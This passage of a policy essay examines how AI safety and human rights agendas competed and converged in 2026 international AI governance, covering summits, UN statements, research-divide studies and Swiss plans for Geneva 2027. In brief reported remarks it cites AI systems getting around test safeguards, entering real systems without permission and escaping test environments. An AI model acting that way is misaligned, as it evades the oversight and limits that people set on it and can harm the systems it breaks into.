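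Another objection is that other harms also cross borders. A company may train its models in one country on data labelled by poorly paid workers in another, then sell the product to police in a third. No single government can easily protect everyone along that chain. Safety advocates can reply that a state can stop its own agencies from using a discriminatory welfare system but has no such control over a dangerous model built abroad. That reply is fair for welfare systems, but it applies poorly to data labelling, so the need for cooperation cannot by itself justify putting catastrophic risk first.

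### How governments returned to the subject in 2026

Amodei spoke at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, but its declaration touched on only one of the three subjects he had raised, which was work. By the standard safety advocates had applied to the Paris summit, New Delhi moved even further away from catastrophic risk.

Governments took the subject up again outside the summit series. On 21 September, as the UN General Assembly was about to hear from world leaders, Norway and Finland led a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and entering real systems without permission. They made three requests:

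- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

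The Finnish copy carries the names of leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had risen to 21 a day later. The 21 included South Africa, which had signed neither the Bletchley nor the New Delhi declaration. The leaders wrote that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and this may have helped bring in governments that want AI for development. They asked that AI comply with international law but did not mention human rights.

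The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the initiative. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questioned what it could achieve without the United States and China, whose laws apply to most of the leading developers. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly the same week that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

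Safety advocates had a different complaint. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's calls for action but wanted each country to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and ban companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. His colleague Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) both called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, which the leaders' text does not include.

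On 23 September the Security Council held what was reportedly its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the session as that month's Council president. Bengio spoke alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He told ambassadors that AI agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". In answer to people who suspect a marketing stunt, he said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He called for governments to license frontier AI, and said the race "is not a law of nature" because the companies choose to run it. The three executives proposed milder measures, namely international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

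France then returned to catastrophic risk, which it had moved away from in 2025. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting where signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) explicitly includes loss of control. Developers promised ways to shut down models, including during training, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories credited several earlier efforts as groundwork, including the Seoul commitments, but not the 2025 Paris summit or the New Delhi summit. The declaration does not mention human rights either.

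The Dutch government lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies as signatories to the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, without Britain or Japan. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. It contains no shared limits on risk, two and a half years after ministers in Seoul set out to agree on thresholds.

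Britain wants to bring in the missing powers through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and India. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that Britain hoped to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal has no agreed text yet, and Trump's position at the UN suggests that American support will be hard to get.

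### Amodei's position in November 2026

Amodei now asks for much more than he did after Paris, when he wanted governments to enforce transparency and support testing. In a September essay, he wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though he still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he argued that the size of the risks depends heavily on what AI's builders and the societies that govern them choose to do, and he proposed principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

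Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei had again asserted, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

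## Whether the two agendas conflict or can be combined

By late 2026 the two groups were asking for some of the same things. Amodei wanted outside testers to have employee-like access to AI companies, and rights advocates at Bletchley had asked three years earlier for independent testing at every stage. The two groups still campaign separately, possibly because they draw on researchers who rarely work together.

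### Two research communities that rarely meet

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for this separation among academics. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as safety, those that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way and mapped which authors had written papers together.

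They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side, and that only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

The divide looks real, but I think the 83.1% overstates it. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both sides or written mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to a side, since the rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) are consistent with that figure if the network contains only those two groups. They also stress that a few people connect the two fields, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But random labels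 gave a similar result, 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the network's overall structure, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

Union officials and human rights lawyers seldom publish at machine learning conferences, so the study provides little evidence about campaigners. It is more relevant to how hosts choose summit guests, because a host who asks a few invited professors to suggest others will probably get names from the same side, even if nobody intends to exclude the other side.

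Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what the papers discuss. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some of them from the websites of safety laboratories and researchers. They then used a language model to score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The scores sorted the papers into four groups:

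- **Disengagement:** 95.4% of papers did little or nothing with the other field's positions.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** 72 papers placed the two sets of concerns side by side without examining where they disagree.
- **Critical bridging:** 59 papers worked on a shared problem while being open about the disagreements.
- **Radical confrontation:** 32 papers, 26 of them from ethics, rejected the other field's framing.

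The 95.4% is less damning than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also counts a paper as disengaged if its author had no reason to mention the other field, as in a technical paper on noisy data. The scores are also fairly rough. When the two researchers scored 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

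Their map of shared problems is more useful to a summit host. Researchers in both fields work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. For example, both groups doubt that current tests measure what developers claim. An ethics researcher may worry that a test doesn't measure a model's effects on people, while a safety researcher may worry that a probe meant to detect truthfulness only detects the word "not". A summit session on what counts as adequate evidence could include both groups without asking either to adopt the other's priorities.

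Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not think bridging is always best. Confrontation can expose who gets to decide what counts as "real" safety work. Disengagement lets researchers continue their work, and coexistence can hold a broad coalition together. But coexistence can also leave some problems unaddressed by either field, and it lets people mention the other side's concerns as cover while changing nothing. The Bletchley organisers chose this kind of division of labour when they left bias to other forums.

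The study is little help with the hardest choices a host makes, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside cases where one field can gain only if the other loses, and they did not study funding. Their results can help a host find topics for a shared session, but not decide which topic the presidents should discuss.

### Whether the shared scientific report covers both

Governments at the summits already share one body of evidence, the International AI Safety Report. Roytburg and Miller cite its January 2025 edition as an example of work that largely neglects bias and fairness. That criticism is too harsh, because the edition has a section on bias in the same chapter as loss of control, and other sections on privacy, jobs and the environment.

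The criticism fits the February 2026 edition better. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed it to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still has sections on jobs and human autonomy, but no longer has them on bias, privacy or the environment. There is a good case for a narrower report that goes deeper, but a minister who relies on this one to prepare for Geneva will learn much more about cyberattacks than about welfare algorithms.

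### Who signed the joint statements of 2026

Three statements in 2026 combined the two agendas to some degree. The broadest, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. It also calls for off-switches, legal liability for developers, protection from AI monopolies, and people's power over their personal data.

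The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, and safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. It also displays the logo of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, whose parent federation signed the 2023 letter against the Bletchley summit's agenda. The logos of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the digital rights group Access Now do not appear.

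The coalition also includes conservative and religious groups, such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders, which may have influenced which rights the text covers. It protects speech, religious practice, association and privacy, but it does not contain the words "discrimination", "surveillance" or "human rights", and it has little about problems such as biased policing tools. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, which makes signing easier but also makes the signatures weaker evidence of agreement.

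Rights groups made a much stronger demand on 29 September, when more than 60 civil society organisations and experts asked governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI. That count comes from the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda reproduces the statement in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). IFEX is an international network of free-expression organisations.

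The signatories wrote that experts warn of an existential threat and, in the same paragraph, that AI is already enabling fraud and surveillance. They would lift the moratorium only after governments and companies met five conditions:

- independent certification of models against safety and human rights standards, including containment and shutdown mechanisms;
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests;
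- a legal duty to prevent human rights and environmental harm throughout the supply chain;
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some forms of recursive self-improvement;
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors, such as health and finance.

This goes further than Amodei's proposals and makes it hard to argue that rights advocates as a group regard catastrophic risk as a distraction. But the statement is not good evidence of an alliance with AI safety advocates, because the signatories describe their work as digital rights, labour rights, racial justice, gender justice and several other causes that do not include AI safety.

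AI Safety Connect published the safety side's counterpart five days earlier, with CeSIA and The Future Society, an AI governance organisation. They named "systematic human rights violations" among the crises governments must prevent, and asked for an enforcement authority, independent auditors and prompt public reporting of incidents. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed, most of which work on AI safety or AI governance. Youth for Privacy also signed, but no large human rights organisation had.

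The statement cites Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who had asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that earlier in September he had warned the Human Rights Council of existential risk and called for international red lines. His support matters because he can raise catastrophic risk as a human rights question without asking rights groups to set their own work aside.

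An earlier text came closer to a joint statement. Mary Robinson, who once held Türk's post, and Media Rights Agenda both signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'* (2025). Bengio signed it too. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things AI must never do, so people could support it without settling which danger should come first, as a summit programme requires.

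### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the June 2027 summit. The summit's two priorities are the use of AI for innovation, wellbeing and social progress, and the conditions for reliable and responsible AI, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will lead the work and help define the themes. The government expects to spend about 6 million francs and has ruled out sponsor influence on the official agenda or political results.

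"Trust" could cover both loss of control and discrimination, or very little of either. The government knows that the Paris summit turned away from safety, which the foreign ministry noted in a discussion paper for the cabinet, EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the minister Albert Rösti called for such a process at a UN meeting in July. Rights groups can hold him to that when invitations go out.

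Members of the Swiss parliament have mostly pressed for more attention to severe risks. In the autumn session, Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion that would require the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from particularly powerful AI. The government opposed the motion but partly shared its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

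The Swiss government was more receptive to a motion backed by every parliamentary group. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who helped bring the motion, described it in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) as a demand for ambition and matching funding, and said the government now recommends accepting it. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that members from all the groups wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. The government seems comfortable with a more ambitious summit but not with an instruction to seek a treaty. Its recommendations settle neither matter, because a motion binds the government only if both chambers of parliament pass it.

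Andrey's own proposals are more specific. He wants international rules for extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become an independent testing body for AI, because developers now largely check their own models. His column does not mention human rights.

Rights advocates have also been organising. On 2 October, 80 organisations and individuals endorsed a letter titled "Centering Human Rights in AI Governance", which appears in the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* (2026). The letter comes from MAP-AI, a project of a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics.

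### Which demands fit together

The sorting below is an interpretation. Neither group has proposed it, and a reasonable person could move some of the rows.

| Demand | Use against catastrophic risk | Use against present harms | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Finding dangerous capabilities before release | Finding discriminatory errors before and during use | One measure can serve both |
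| Incident reporting | Learning from escapes and attacks | Learning from wrongful decisions | One measure can serve both |
| Legal liability for developers | Making reckless development costly | Compensating people AI has harmed | One measure can serve both |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Keeping people able to correct AI | Little direct use | Side by side |
| Human rights checks on supply chains | Little direct use | Protecting data labellers and others | Side by side |
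| Rules on openly released models | Restricting access to prevent misuse | Keeping access so a few firms do not hold all the power | Partly competing |
| Leaders' time and scarce seats | More hours and experts on frontier AI | More hours and affected people in the room | Competing |

The first three rows depend heavily on drafting. Suppose governments in Geneva agree that companies must report "serious incidents". If the definition covers only deaths, cyberattacks and models escaping their test environments, an algorithm that wrongly stops food support for thousands of families may go unreported. One more sentence could add large-scale loss of a legal entitlement to the definition, and the same office could receive both kinds of report. But the office would need more staff to investigate them, so the two groups would still have to argue for a larger budget or compete for shares of a small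 one.

Testing has the same problem. Andrey's proposed institute could check whether a model helps with a cyberattack and whether it treats job applicants fairly, but these are different tests. A certificate would have to list what the testers examined, because it could mislead people if the institute had run only one of them.

Some technical safeguards also conflict with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite findings that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A summit host can't resolve such conflicts through negotiation, but governments could fund research into them and ask developers to disclose who is worse off as a result.

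The two agendas compete most clearly for leaders' time, but even there the Swiss have some room to accommodate both. A leaders' session on independent testing could hear from a frontier model evaluator and from someone who lost benefits because of a bad automated decision. Both groups would get less time than they want, but they would be asking for the same power to inspect, which is harder for a government to dismiss than two separate lists of demands.

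### Whether rights language costs signatures

A host who wants to control catastrophic risk has another reason to hesitate over strong rights language, which might drive away the governments whose cooperation matters most, especially the United States and China.

The summit declarations give this fear only weak support, because China's decisions to sign don't follow the amount of rights language in the texts. China signed the Bletchley declaration and the Paris one, which had much stronger rights language. It also signed the New Delhi declaration, which had none, but neither of the Seoul texts.

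The American record seems to fit the argument better, since the United States signed at Bletchley and New Delhi but refused in Paris, though its government had changed between Bletchley and Paris. The new government reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity and diversity, which suggests that equality language may have led it not to sign, but there is no public evidence that the words "human rights" did.

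The record number of signatures in New Delhi does little to show whether leaving out human rights attracts signatories, because that text left out much else too. The September leaders' statement and the November Paris declaration also left out human rights, but still did not win over the United States or China.

The 41 governments of the Freedom Online Coalition have called for AI governance based firmly on human rights law (Media Rights Agenda, *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026), so a text with strong rights language would probably have a fair number of supporters from the start.

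A better test would be to compare successive drafts of one declaration and record which government objected to which words. Without that comparison, Switzerland could follow Seoul's example and issue two texts. A broad Geneva declaration could keep the short rights wording that China and the United States accepted at Bletchley, and a second text could set firmer duties for governments willing to take them on. Rights advocates would have reason to be wary, because the governments most likely to sign the second text are probably the ones that need it least.
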